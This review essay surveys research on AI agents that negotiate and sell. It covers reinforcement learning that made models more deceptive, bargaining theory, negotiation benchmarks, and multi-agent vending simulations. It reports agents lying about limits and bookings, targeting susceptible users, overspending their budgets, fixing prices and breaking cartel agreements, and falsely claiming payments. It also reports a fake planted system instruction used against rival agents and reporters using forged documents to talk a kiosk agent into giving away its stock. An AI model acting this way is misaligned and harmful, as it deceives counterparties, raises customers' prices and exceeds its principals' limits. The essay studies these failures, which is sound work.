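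Some of the fabrications were errors rather than lies. Wei and colleagues asked the models whether made-up claims from the trials were true, and models at later stages of training accepted more of the same claims. But failing to recognize fabrications can't be the main reason for the models' conduct. After the researchers also trained them to spot fabrications, the models became almost perfect at it but used misleading or coercive tactics about as often as before.

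Misrepresentation and logical argument were both associated with large shifts in the juror's belief, so the reward did not specifically favour dishonesty. When a reward depends only on persuasion, training can reinforce whichever of the two is easier to find.

### Training agents to haggle

Several experiments in 2026 trained agents to bargain over prices, with money as the reward. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to negotiate over groceries such as rice. The reward was the agent's share of the available surplus, or zero if there was no deal. GPT-5.2, which knew both sides' reservation prices, rated honesty from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (full openness), with 2 for withholding information without lying.

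Training a seller raised its prices by 35% or 47% of the available surplus, depending on the algorithm, and lowered its honesty rating by up to 0.72 points. Training a buyer lowered prices by about 45% of the surplus and lowered the buyer's honesty rating by 0.35 points. In the more extreme seller case, the average price was above the buyer's reservation price, so buyers lost money on average. This happened partly because the buyer agent, an untrained Qwen3-8B, agreed to pay more than its reservation price even though it had information about that price.

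The agents' words may have changed less than the drop in honesty suggests. In a negotiation that Miceli-Barone and colleagues reproduce, a model trained in both roles wrote messages almost as bland as before, but its prices changed. A judge that knows the true limits could read a greedy offer as misleading. Training one model to play both sides also caused more negotiations to fail and reduced the market's total surplus by up to 14% of what was available.

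The reward can protect the agent's own principal without protecting the other side. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 buyer. For a completed deal, the reward was

R = (B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P the price and C the seller's cost. Failing to agree earned zero, and offering more than the budget earned −1. Training raised the buyer's share of the surplus in completed deals from 24% to 84%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort. Offers above the budget fell from 10.35% to 0.10%.

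The reward did not penalize lying. In one negotiation, the trained buyer had a budget of $56 for a beauty product listed at $70. It opened at $10, rose to $30 and said, "I can go no higher." The seller accepted. The untrained model had offered $50 and then its full $56. The trained buyer's statement was false and probably helped to lower the price, though many people would call this ordinary haggling. One example can't show how often the buyer lied, and the researchers did not measure honesty.

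Research on sellers also focuses on profit. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, Liu (2026) rewarded a seller for its economic results and found that it learned to seek out the buyers who would pay the most. *Learning to Sell* (2026) scores its sellers on measures such as surplus, completed deals and broken instructions, none of which would detect a false claim about a product.

A badly designed reward can hurt the principal too. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), agents first learned from examples to be selective about deals. Reinforcement learning then made them less selective, because accepting a bad deal and walking away from it both earned a reward of zero.

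### Learning whom to deceive

Training can also teach an agent to mislead only the people who fall for it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one task, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. The users couldn't see the failure and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to say the booking had succeeded.

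In another task, the model talked to users about personal problems such as drug use. Only 2% of the users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour. It learned to identify those users from their descriptions and encourage the behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

The experiment shows that a model can find and exploit a small group of susceptible users. A seller agent that learned from sales in the same way might be honest with careful buyer agents, including any that a marketplace used for inspections, and mislead the rest. The experiment does not show how often bad conduct earns good ratings in practice, because the researchers built situations in which it would.

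### Training compared with prompting

Agents also mislead without any of this training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five unmodified models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and all had average honesty ratings between 1.1 and 1.4, below the level for merely withholding information. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), bidding agents had deception rates above 84% when their instructions did not mention deception. Agents given explicit permission to deceive did so more, but did not win more often.

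Training can increase deception even when the instructions stay the same. The evidence is strong for Wei and colleagues' prosecutors, fairly good for the trained hagglers, and suggestive for El and Zou's sales pitches. It comes almost entirely from small open models, so we can't infer from it how much a leading commercial model would change.

Training may also make honesty instructions less effective. Tang and colleagues fixed Gemini's listings by adding one sentence about accuracy. El and Zou's models had a similar sentence in their instructions and still became somewhat more misleading. Wei and colleagues gave some models definitions of every acceptable and unacceptable tactic. The definitions reduced unacceptable tactics per case by 6% to 14% before training, but the models soon returned to those tactics during training. Their written reasoning showed that they could still identify the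 forbidden tactics they were using.

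## What happens when agents bargain with each other?

Even when nobody lies, an agent can lose its principal's money by conceding too much, or by holding out until a worthwhile deal falls through. Economists have studied both problems since the 1950s. Their work is the starting point for cooperative AI, a young field of research on how AI systems with different interests can reach outcomes that are good for all of them.

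### Splitting the surplus

Restaurant D can make a gluten-free dinner for $15, and the woman with coeliac disease values it at $40. In *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), John Nash proposed the best-known rule for picking a price in between. He set four conditions. The deal should leave no gains unused, and it should treat the two sides alike if their positions are alike. It should not depend on the units in which each side measures its gains, or on options the two would not have chosen anyway. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to maximize the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal.

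If she would otherwise go without dinner and D would otherwise sell nothing, that product is

(40 − P) × (P − 15)

It is largest at a price of $27.50, where each side gains $12.50.

An outside option is what a side can get if the talks fail, and a better one moves the price. Suppose she could order from restaurant A for $22, which would leave her $18 better off. The product becomes (40 − P − 18) × (P − 15), and the price drops to $18.50. When both sides care only about money, the price is halfway between the most the buyer would pay, given her alternative, and the least the seller would accept.

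| What D's agent believes about her alternative | Price | Her surplus | D's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has none | $27.50 | $12.50 | $12.50 |
| She can get A's dinner for $22 | $18.50 | $21.50 | $3.50 |
| She can get the same dinner elsewhere for $16 | $15.50 | $24.50 | $0.50 |

If A's $16 offer is real, finding and mentioning it is skilled bargaining, but if her agent made it up, that is manipulation. Both lower the price in the same way, and D's agent may be unable to tell them apart.

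How far an alternative moves the price depends on how the two sides bargain. Ken Binmore, Ariel Rubinstein and Asher Wolinsky analysed this in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (1986). If they take turns making offers and she can leave for A whenever she likes, D only has to match her alternative, so the price would fall to $22, a smaller drop than Nash's formula suggests.

### Sending a stubborn agent

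Thomas Schelling pointed out in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up the power to concede, for example by sending an agent. If the agent has instructions it cannot change, and the other side knows this, the other side can only accept or reject the offer. An agent whose incentives differ from those of the party it represents can have the same effect. An insurance company can threaten to go to court more credibly than the driver it insures, because it has a reputation to protect in later cases.

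Suppose that her agent will never pay more than $18, and D's agent can see that the limit is fixed. D can then earn $3 or nothing, so it should accept. But D can send a stubborn agent too, one that never sells for less than $37. Each cell below gives her surplus and then D's profit:

| | D's agent is flexible | D's agent insists on $37 |
|---|---|---|
| Her agent is flexible | $12.50, $12.50 | $3, $22 |
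| Her agent insists on $18 | $22, $3 | $0, $0 |

Game theorists call this a game of chicken. Each side wants to be stubborn if the other will give way, but two stubborn agents reach no deal. If each side chooses its agent without knowing the other's choice, there is an equilibrium in which each sends a stubborn one 76% of the time. At that rate, stubborn and flexible agents earn the same on average. But 58% of the negotiations fail, and each side gains an average of $5.28, less than half of what each would gain if both agents were flexible.

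A firm can easily program a price limit into its agent. It's harder to convince the other side that the limit is real, because an agent can say it can't go higher whether or not that's true. One buyer agent that researchers trained to haggle said it couldn't go above $30 when its budget was $56.

### Good deals lost to private information

Nash assumed that each side knows what a deal is worth to the other. Usually neither does, and this alone can prevent good deals.

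Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983) that no bargaining procedure can guarantee every worthwhile trade if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody else subsidizes them. The theorem assumes one buyer and one seller of a single item, who both want to maximize their expected gain in money. Each knows only its own value for the item. The two values are independent, and their possible ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure in advance that a trade is worthwhile. The result applies to haggling, auctions and mediation, however clever the agents are.

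But both sides gain by misstating what the deal is worth to them. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson worked out an example in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). The buyer and the seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose the value of the dinner to the woman and its cost to D are each equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $40. In the best-known equilibrium, the buyer writes down two thirds of her value plus $3.33, and the seller writes down two thirds of its cost plus $10. If the dinner is worth $27 to her and costs D $20, she offers $21.33 and D asks for $23.33, so they don't trade, even though a deal would have created $7 of surplus.

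In this example, the two trade only if her value exceeds D's cost by at least $10. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but these are the least valuable ones, so they lose only 16% of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no voluntary, unsubsidized procedure can do better here, so a failed negotiation doesn't prove that either agent bargained badly. The losses shrink as more buyers and sellers join the market, since a trader with many rivals gains less by misstating its value.

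### How cooperative AI frames the problem

In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues name four things that help agents cooperate: understanding one another, communicating, making credible commitments, and having institutions such as laws and market rules. Each could rescue a deal that would otherwise fail. For example, the seller's agent might work out what the buyer would really pay, or the buyer might be able to prove it. They also warn that these abilities can do harm, because an agent can use a better understanding of its counterpart to deceive it, and can commit to threats as well as promises.

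*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) groups failures by what the agents want. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete may collude, as when rival sellers agree on prices. A missed dinner deal is a mild case of conflict, because the two sides want different prices and both end up worse off. The paper traces such failures to private information, which also makes deception possible, and to the lack of credible commitments. Commitments can also cause failures if an agent cannot drop one that turns out to be a mistake.

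All this theory assumes that agents know their own interests and act on them. It doesn't cover an agent that sells a dinner for $12 because it lost track of the dinner's $15 cost, so experiments are needed to measure how often that happens.

### Haggling over phones, cars and houses

Zhu and colleagues had nine models bargain over 50 products, including electronics, vehicles and homes, in about 20,000 negotiations of up to 30 rounds each. Each model played both buyer and seller against all nine models, including itself. The researchers gave each seller a wholesale cost and each buyer a budget, which ranged from 120% of the list price down to 80% of the seller's cost.

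To see how much a weak agent costs its principal, researchers looked at 39 negotiations that ended in a deal for every pairing in the table. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the strongest bargainers in the test.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount off the list price |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% |
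| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% |

Zhu and colleagues report that the seller using GPT-3.5 earned 14% less than the seller using DeepSeek-R1. That figure compares what buyers paid, and the loss of profit is much greater. For example, their data include a Toyota Camry with a list price of $26,995 and an estimated cost of $21,596. The dealer makes about $3,750 at a 6.1% discount but about $700, or 81% less, at a 17.4% discount. A buyer who uses GPT-3.5 instead of DeepSeek-R1 pays about $840 more for the same car.

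These differences are in skill, as the weaker agents closed deals that their principals had authorized, but on worse terms. Choosing a good agent mattered more for sellers than for buyers. The best and worst buyer agents' discounts differed by only 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, but the gap between the best and worst sellers was 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. This may be because the seller knew both the list price and the cost, while the buyer knew only the list price, so a skilled seller had more information to use.

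A seller's total profit depended on how many deals it closed as well as its profit margin on each one. GPT-4o-mini had the highest margin per deal but closed few deals, which hurt its total profit. GPT-4.1 balanced margin with number of deals and earned 13.3 times as much in total as GPT-3.5.

### Breaking the principal's own limits

Zhu and colleagues also recorded five kinds of failure that cost a principal money or time:

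| What went wrong | How often | Whose principal lost |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer agent paid more than its budget | 0.4% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.8% (Qwen2.5-7B) of negotiations | The buyer |
| Seller agent sold below cost | 0.3% (o4-mini) to 7.9% (Qwen2.5-7B) of negotiations | The seller |
| Buyer agent paid more than the list price | Mostly with large budgets, and only in four of the nine models | The buyer |
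| Talks ran for 30 rounds without a decision | Most often when weak buyer agents had small budgets | Both, in wasted computing |
| Buyer agent with a large budget settled early | Discounts up to 9 percentage points smaller than with small budgets | The buyer |

The first two are plain errors. Each agent broke a limit stated in its instructions, without being deceived. All the overspending happened with the three budgets below the list price, which implies a rate of about 20% for Qwen2.5-7B with those budgets. A payment system that enforced the buyer's spending limit would have blocked these purchases.

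The smallest budget tested whether agents could walk away from a deal. If a product costs the seller $100 and the buyer has only $80, no price suits both, and a deal at $90 puts the seller below cost and the buyer over budget. Even o4-mini, which never sold below cost with the other budgets, sometimes did with this one.

Buyer agents that paid more than the list price had often revealed their budgets first, which is on the border between weak bargaining and manipulation. The early settlement figure overstates the problem, because a buyer whose budget is below the list price can only buy at a discount. Comparing budgets of 100% and 120% of the list price would be fairer.

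Better bargainers tended to make fewer of these errors, but the link was moderate. OpenAI's o3 was the best overall at moving prices in its principal's favour, yet it went over budget in 2.7% of its negotiations, more than seven times as often as GPT-4o-mini. A firm that chose its agent only by the prices it got could miss this overspending. The exact rates are out of date, since all nine models have newer successors.

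### A market in colleagues' belongings

Unlike those negotiations, Project Deal involved real money. Anthropic ran this market for 69 of its employees in December 2025 and described it in April 2026. Each employee had a budget of $100, which the company paid out afterwards as a gift card, adjusted for what they had bought and sold. Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to trade, at what prices, and how their agents should behave. The agents then posted and haggled in ordinary language on the company's Slack.

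The market ran four times in parallel:

| Run | Agents | Could employees watch? | Did the goods change hands? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Opus 4.5 | No | No |

In Run A, the agents closed 186 deals worth a little over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents.

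Opus also got better prices. Among the 44 items sold by an Opus agent in one mixed run and a Haiku agent in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average. Across all 782 deals, after accounting for the models on both sides, Opus sellers got an estimated $2.68 more and Opus buyers paid an estimated $2.45 less. Each difference is more than a tenth of the average price, which was about $20. Buyers and sellers benefited about equally from a better agent, unlike in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues. The sellers' advantage in that experiment may have come from knowing the wholesale cost, which no seller in Project Deal was told, but the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

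Anthropic also reports that Opus sellers got an average of $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. This $5.55 gap is more than twice the estimated effect of the buyer's model, probably in part because the two groups of deals involved different items.

Opus got more than Haiku for a lab-grown ruby without any deception. It asked for $60 and let several interested agents bid the price up to $65, while Haiku asked for $40 and let a buyer talk it down to $35.

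The agents also made some odd mistakes. In a long exchange about borrowing a colleague's dog for a day, one agent said it had replied slowly because it was busy moving into a new flat. This was false, but it didn't benefit the agent's principal, so it looks more like a model slipping into a human role than an attempt at manipulation.

### What the employees asked for and noticed

Some employees told their agents to be friendly, and others told them to bargain hard. Anthropic found no statistically significant effect of aggressive instructions on sales or prices. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but most of that gap was explained by their asking prices, which they had set about $26 higher.

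The data are too thin to firmly support Anthropic's conclusion that the model mattered much more than the instructions. Aggressive sellers were 5.2 percentage points more likely to sell an item, with a 95% range, calculated from the published p-value, of about −8 to +18 points. That range includes effects more than twice as large as Opus's seven-point advantage, which was not quite significant either. For aggressive buyers, the range runs from paying about $3 less to about $4.50 more, so they may have saved as much as Opus buyers did. People also chose their own instructions, whereas Anthropic assigned the models in the mixed runs at random.

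The employees rated Opus and Haiku deals as almost equally fair, despite the gap. They also ranked the results of all four runs before learning which models they had. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus run and 11 the Haiku run. At least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for the difference to be statistically significant, so some may have noticed the gap, but the test was too small to tell. They may also have cared less about a few dollars per deal than about whether their agent found something they wanted.

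Anthropic tested its own models on its own staff, and it had a commercial interest in finding that its more expensive model gets better deals. It did publish its statistical methods and its non-significant results. The agents also represented colleagues who would meet to hand over the goods, whereas companies bargaining with strangers would have more reason to mislead them.

### Warm agents and ruthless ones

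*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger test of instructions, a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Participants from more than 40 countries, 278 in all, wrote instructions for bargaining agents, which played 180,098 negotiations. All the agents ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions.

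In the final round, every agent bargained with every other agent twice over each of three deals: the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job contract. An agent that failed to agree on the chair gained nothing. In the contract talks, each side could earn up to 3,500 points and got 500 if there was no agreement. Another model, GPT-4.5, scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and empathy, and for dominance, meaning firmness and pushing for one's own side.

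| Outcome | Warmer agents | More dominant agents |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of reaching a deal | Higher | Lower |
| Gain in price talks, including failed ones | Higher | Higher |
| Points in contract talks, including failed ones | Higher | No clear effect |
| Points in contract talks that ended in a deal | Lower | Higher |
| Other agent's satisfaction | Higher | No clear effect |

Warm agents reached more agreements, although dominant agents got better terms in the deals they closed. A warm agent could therefore gain more overall. For example, one that closed 90% of its deals and gained $10 from each would average $9 per negotiation, while a dominant agent that closed 60% and gained $14 from each would average $8.40. The dominant agents' failures resemble those of Schelling's stubborn delegates, except that these agents could have given way.

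One entrant called its agent "The Art of the Deal" and told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. According to MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), other agents walked away from it so often that it did poorly even at winning money. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all and then use what it learned to extract as much value as possible, and it did well at both. Listening carefully to bargain better is an ordinary skill, so whether its method was manipulation depends on what it said.

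The competition's clearest manipulator was "Inject+Voss". It sent its opponents what looked like a system instruction, asking them to list their opening offer, a middle offer and their best one. It promised them that their answers "will not be visible to me, so be as honest as possible." When an opponent later offered worse terms than it had revealed, Inject+Voss asked how it was supposed to accept them, a technique from the negotiation coach Chris Voss. The agent was among the best at winning value but in the bottom 12% for opponent satisfaction, which counted towards the prize and so held it back. In a single sale to a stranger, the agent's owner might not care whether the other side was satisfied.

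The overall winner, "NegoMate", won through preparation. Before each negotiation, it worked out its goals, how much each issue mattered, the other side's likely priorities and when to walk away, and it hid this reasoning from its opponent. It earned the most points of any agent in the contract talks, and its opponents were the second most satisfied. This was skill rather than manipulation, because an agent can keep its plans private without deceiving anyone.

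The competition does not prove that adding warmth to an agent's instructions would raise its profits. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and the warmest instructions may also have been the best in other ways. In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Walsh quotes Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, as saying that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives and has to keep negotiating. Nash's model would predict this, because a side with a poor outside option loses more if the talks fail.

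Instructions had clear effects in the competition but not in Project Deal, but the two results are compatible. Vaccaro and colleagues had enough negotiations to detect effects that would be too small to see among Project Deal's 69 people. Their participants also tested and revised their instructions, while Anthropic's employees mostly expressed a preference in a short interview. Newer models may also be harder to trick. In Magentic Marketplace, the leading models of 2025 mostly ignored instructions planted in business descriptions.

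### Quick agreements that waste value

When agents negotiate over several issues at once, they can reach deals most of the time and still waste a lot of value. In *Mind or Message?* (2026), 160 pairs of agents reached a deal 96.2% of the time, in about six turns on average. Only 0.7% of the deals were Pareto optimal, meaning that no other deal would have made one side better off without hurting the other. On average, the agents lost 20.5% of the value they could have created together.

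In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same thing on one issue, which should have made it easy to settle. For example, a landlord and a tenant might both prefer a lease that starts in June but settle on July because each assumes that the other wants something different. The agents missed the shared optimum on this issue in 76.6% of their deals, while a package picked at random from those that both sides would accept would miss it about 75% of the time. The agents did slightly better on total value than random packages, which lost 24.1% of it.

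These failures are plain errors, since neither side gained from them and they didn't require lying. A principal would have trouble spotting them because the transcripts look like competent negotiations and both sides accept the result. NegoMate's result in the MIT competition suggests that preparation can help. It was in the top 1% for the total value its deals created, although the tasks and the measure were different.

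Agents may also be too cautious. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2026) compared 216 people, several leading language models and purpose-built statistical agents in the same multi-player trading games. The statistical agents earned the most by making aggressive proposals, even though others often rejected them. The language models traded more conservatively and earned about as much as the people. An aggressive style can therefore succeed, although it backfired for "The Art of the Deal". One likely reason is that an agent loses little from a rejected proposal if it can make another, whereas an agent in the MIT competition gained little or nothing from a negotiation if its opponent walked away.

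### A kiosk talked out of its stock

All of these agents bargained with other agents, and most followed a set procedure, but people are more inventive. Joanna Stern's *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine. It Lost Hundreds of Dollars* (December 2025) describes a vending kiosk in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, run by a Claude agent that Anthropic and Andon Labs had set up. Reporters persuaded the agent to cut its prices to zero, and it gave away nearly all of its stock, including a PlayStation 5 that it had agreed to buy for marketing. After the developers added a second agent to supervise the first, the reporters used forged board documents to make everything free again.

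The forged documents were manipulation, but agreeing to give away a games console was an error that a shopkeeper with any grasp of the costs would have avoided, even under pressure from customers. The reporters were trying to break the system, so the kiosk is weak evidence of how often ordinary customers would succeed. It does show that a seller agent with control over prices can give away its whole stock in one conversation, rather than just accept a thin margin.

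## Do rival seller agents deceive each other or fix prices by message?

The newsroom kiosk had no competitors, but Andon Labs also runs a simulation in which several agents operate vending machines on the same street and can message one another. Unlike Tang and colleagues' sellers, these agents can agree on prices, break the agreement, or falsely tell a rival that they have paid for goods.

### A year on Bay Street

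The simulation grew out of *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a single-player test of whether an agent could stay coherent over a long job. Each step of running a vending machine is easy, but the agents' performance often deteriorated over time. In the current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs the business for a simulated year and is scored on its final bank balance.

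Vending-Bench Arena puts these businesses, usually four of them, side by side in San Francisco. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) describes the rules. Each agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee, and a business that misses the fee for ten days in a row has to close. The agent finds suppliers, orders stock and sets its own retail prices. It can see its rivals' prices and stock, email them, and send them money or goods. Each email reaches only one recipient, so an agent that wants a cartel has to recruit members one at a time. Each agent's score depends only on its own profit.

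The instructions tell the agents to run their business profitably. Li and colleagues searched 52 archived prompts and found no instruction for or against deception or collusion. In games from July 2026, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the agents knew their rivals were AIs but not which models, because they saw only human names. They could also complain to a management office, which accepted complaints but never acted on them.

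### Three dollars for water

In the best-known episode, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Opus 4.6, trading as Charlie Downs, emailed Gemini to suggest that they both charge $2.50 for standard items, such as crisps and sweets, and $3.00 for water, and said that the others were already discussing this. Li and colleagues reprint the email with part of the agent's reasoning, in which it treats contacting Gemini about prices as a routine task for the day, like ordering more stock.

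The price of water rose to $3, according to Futurism, and Opus 4.6 wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!" Customers bore the loss, since the cartel ran the only machines on the street. The email also offered Gemini supplier contacts, but these may not have helped it, because the magazine Inc. reports that Opus 4.6 deliberately steered rivals to expensive suppliers and kept its own cheap ones secret. That hurt the rivals, and also their customers if the rivals passed on the higher costs.

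Later games used different models. The table draws on Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Inc. Russia for the July games, and Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

| Models | Games | Who tried to fix prices |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 | 5 | Only Fable 5 proposed it. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations, GPT-5.5 never did |
| Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 | 6 | Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in every game. Sol proposed at least one |
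| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol, Grok 4.7 | 4 | Nobody |

Andon Labs also ran Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in other business simulations, where Fable formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in ten. Fable sent rivals roughly six times as many emails as Opus did, but this doesn't fully explain the difference in cartels, because a larger share of Fable's emails concerned coordination.

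An agent's emails may not reveal its pricing plans. NeuronFeed's *claude fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*, a secondhand summary of the tests, describes a case in which Fable refused a cartel invitation in writing while privately planning to match its competitors' prices.

Similar proposals appear outside vending. The forum post *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents* describes simulated auctions in which sellers could message each other. One agent with a cost of $65 suggested that nobody ask for less than $66. Another, running on OpenAI's o4-mini, said it would ask for $79, told its rival to ask for at least $80 so that the rival would lose, and offered to take turns in the next batch.

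### An agreement undercut by a cent

In one of the July games, GPT-5.6 Sol messaged its rivals to propose that nobody sell a bottled drink for less than $2.15. The drinks cost $1.50 wholesale, so the agreement would guarantee everyone a margin of at least 65 cents per drink. Once its rivals had agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight. The next day Opus also cut its price to $2.14, and Sol demanded that the management office fine or disqualify Opus.

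To see why cheating pays, suppose customers buy 30 bottles a day, always from the cheapest machine. If all three sellers charge $2.15, each sells ten bottles and earns $6.50. By charging one cent less, Sol sells all 30 and earns $19.20. If the others then match its price, each seller earns $6.40 a day. Sol gains $12.70 on the first day and loses ten cents a day afterwards, so the losses would take 127 days to cancel the gain. Matching Sol's price is a very weak punishment. To deter Sol, its rivals would have to cut their prices much further, which would also reduce their own profits.

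Opus's principal lost a night of water sales because Opus kept the agreement. Customers saved a cent a bottle but still paid 64 cents more than the wholesale price, so breaking a cartel doesn't necessarily bring back competitive prices.

Over the six games, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol two and Kimi one. We don't know how many agreements held, so these counts don't show how often each agent broke them. Opus 5 sometimes planned to break an agreement while it was still negotiating it, so its offers look more like a way to keep a rival's prices high while it undercut them than like price-fixing. It also sold stock to rivals wholesale, gave discounts only to those that charged the retail prices it wanted, and threatened a price war against those that refused.

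Other cartels ended in a similar way. In simulations by Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, who worked with Andon Labs, three agents formed a cartel they called the Bay Street Triumvirate. It broke up when one member found another undercutting the agreed prices and called this a "declaration of war" (Harvard Gazette, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*, 2026).

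### What 2,583 emails contained

To measure how common such conduct is, Li and colleagues, one of whom works at Andon Labs, classified all 2,583 emails between agents in 20 Arena games. The agents ran on 13 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

An email counted as misaligned if it contained a threat, a manipulation attempt, a proposal or hint to coordinate retail prices, or a false factual claim. A proposal counted even if nobody acted on it. Agreeing to buy inventory together did not count, because these tiny businesses had no power over their suppliers.

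Claude Sonnet 4.6 classified the emails without seeing which models had written them. It also listed the factual claims that could be checked, such as "I sent you $40 yesterday", and a program compared them with the simulation's records. Finally, Sonnet read summaries of the senders' reasoning to look for intent.

Sonnet flagged 325 emails as misaligned, or 12.6% of the total, with at least one in every game. About 65% of the flagged emails contained false factual claims and about 21% concerned price coordination, so roughly one in 40 of all emails attempted to fix prices or hinted at it. Judge models from Google and OpenAI flagged 11.5% and 10.4% of all emails. All three judges may have missed many. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand and found seven misaligned ones, of which Sonnet caught four.

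The share of emails judged misaligned ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across models, though some models sent only a few dozen emails. Sonnet 4.6, which judged the emails, had the highest rate, so it doesn't seem to have been lenient with its own. Models that earned more when playing alone were neither more nor less likely to send misaligned emails, and they did not single out weaker rivals.

### Lies or bad bookkeeping

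Most of the false claims were about payments or deliveries that had supposedly taken place, and they may well have been mistakes. Sonnet could read the reasoning behind 131 of the emails with false claims and found no plan to deceive in any of them. The other two judges found such plans in four and five cases. Among the other kinds of misaligned email, Sonnet found intent in 33 of 87 cases, mostly involving collusion. These figures are minimums because the judges saw only summaries of the reasoning. The audit also found 69 emails that looked harmless but whose senders knowingly misrepresented something.

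The agents could have avoided many of the errors. A banking tool listed their recent transactions, and 73% of the false payment claims came within a simulated day of the agent reading that list. Li and colleagues could not tell whether the agents had misread it, forgotten it or ignored it. A rival that ships 40 cans because of a payment that never happened loses the same stock whether the other agent lied or got confused.

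In the Harvard Gazette, Soltes says that the misconduct in his study "was not an accident", and gives unpaid refunds and price-fixing as examples. Li and colleagues' results support him on price-fixing, but much less on false claims about payments. Both studies draw on the same collection of Arena games, so they don't independently confirm each other.

Li and colleagues could check whether agents carried out 525 offers to send a rival money or goods. They did so for 57% of the offers in misaligned emails but only 31% of those in ordinary ones. The researchers take this as evidence that misaligned emails were more than empty talk. The gap could instead arise because ordinary emails contained more sales offers that the rival turned down. The comparison also rests on only 58 offers in misaligned emails.

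### When agents misbehaved

An agent was more likely to send a rival a misaligned email if the rival had recently sent it one, or if the agent was low on stock. Either condition would raise a 10% rate to about 15%. The evidence for the first link is stronger, because the link with low stock was not statistically significant when the other judges' labels were used. Part of the first link comes from agents accepting cartel offers, which counts as a misaligned reply.

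The odds of a misaligned email fell by about 10% every 30 days, to roughly a quarter of their initial level by the end of the year. Li and colleagues had expected agents to behave worse towards the end, when rivals have little time left to retaliate. Some badly behaved agents went bankrupt and dropped out, but that can't fully explain the decline, which also appears within individual agents. The agents may have tested their rivals early on and then settled into a routine.

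### Did it raise profits?

Li and colleagues did not test whether misaligned emails earned the sender more money. Models made an average of $1,447 in the Arena and $3,076 when they played alone, but having to share customers would probably have lowered their Arena earnings even if every model had been honest.

The episodes give mixed evidence on whether deception and price-fixing help a seller. Opus 4.6's cartel raised the price of water, and Sol took a night's sales from Opus 5 by breaking a promise. But Fable 5, the only model to propose cartels in its games, finished last, behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted one. GPT-5.5 may have benefited from its rivals' agreements, because a seller outside a cartel can charge slightly less than its members and take their customers.

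Fixing prices can also hurt the agent's own principal. Under American and European law, an agreement between competitors to fix prices is an offence even if nobody keeps it. A shop owner who asked an agent only to run the business profitably could be fined for an agreement the agent made by email without his knowledge.

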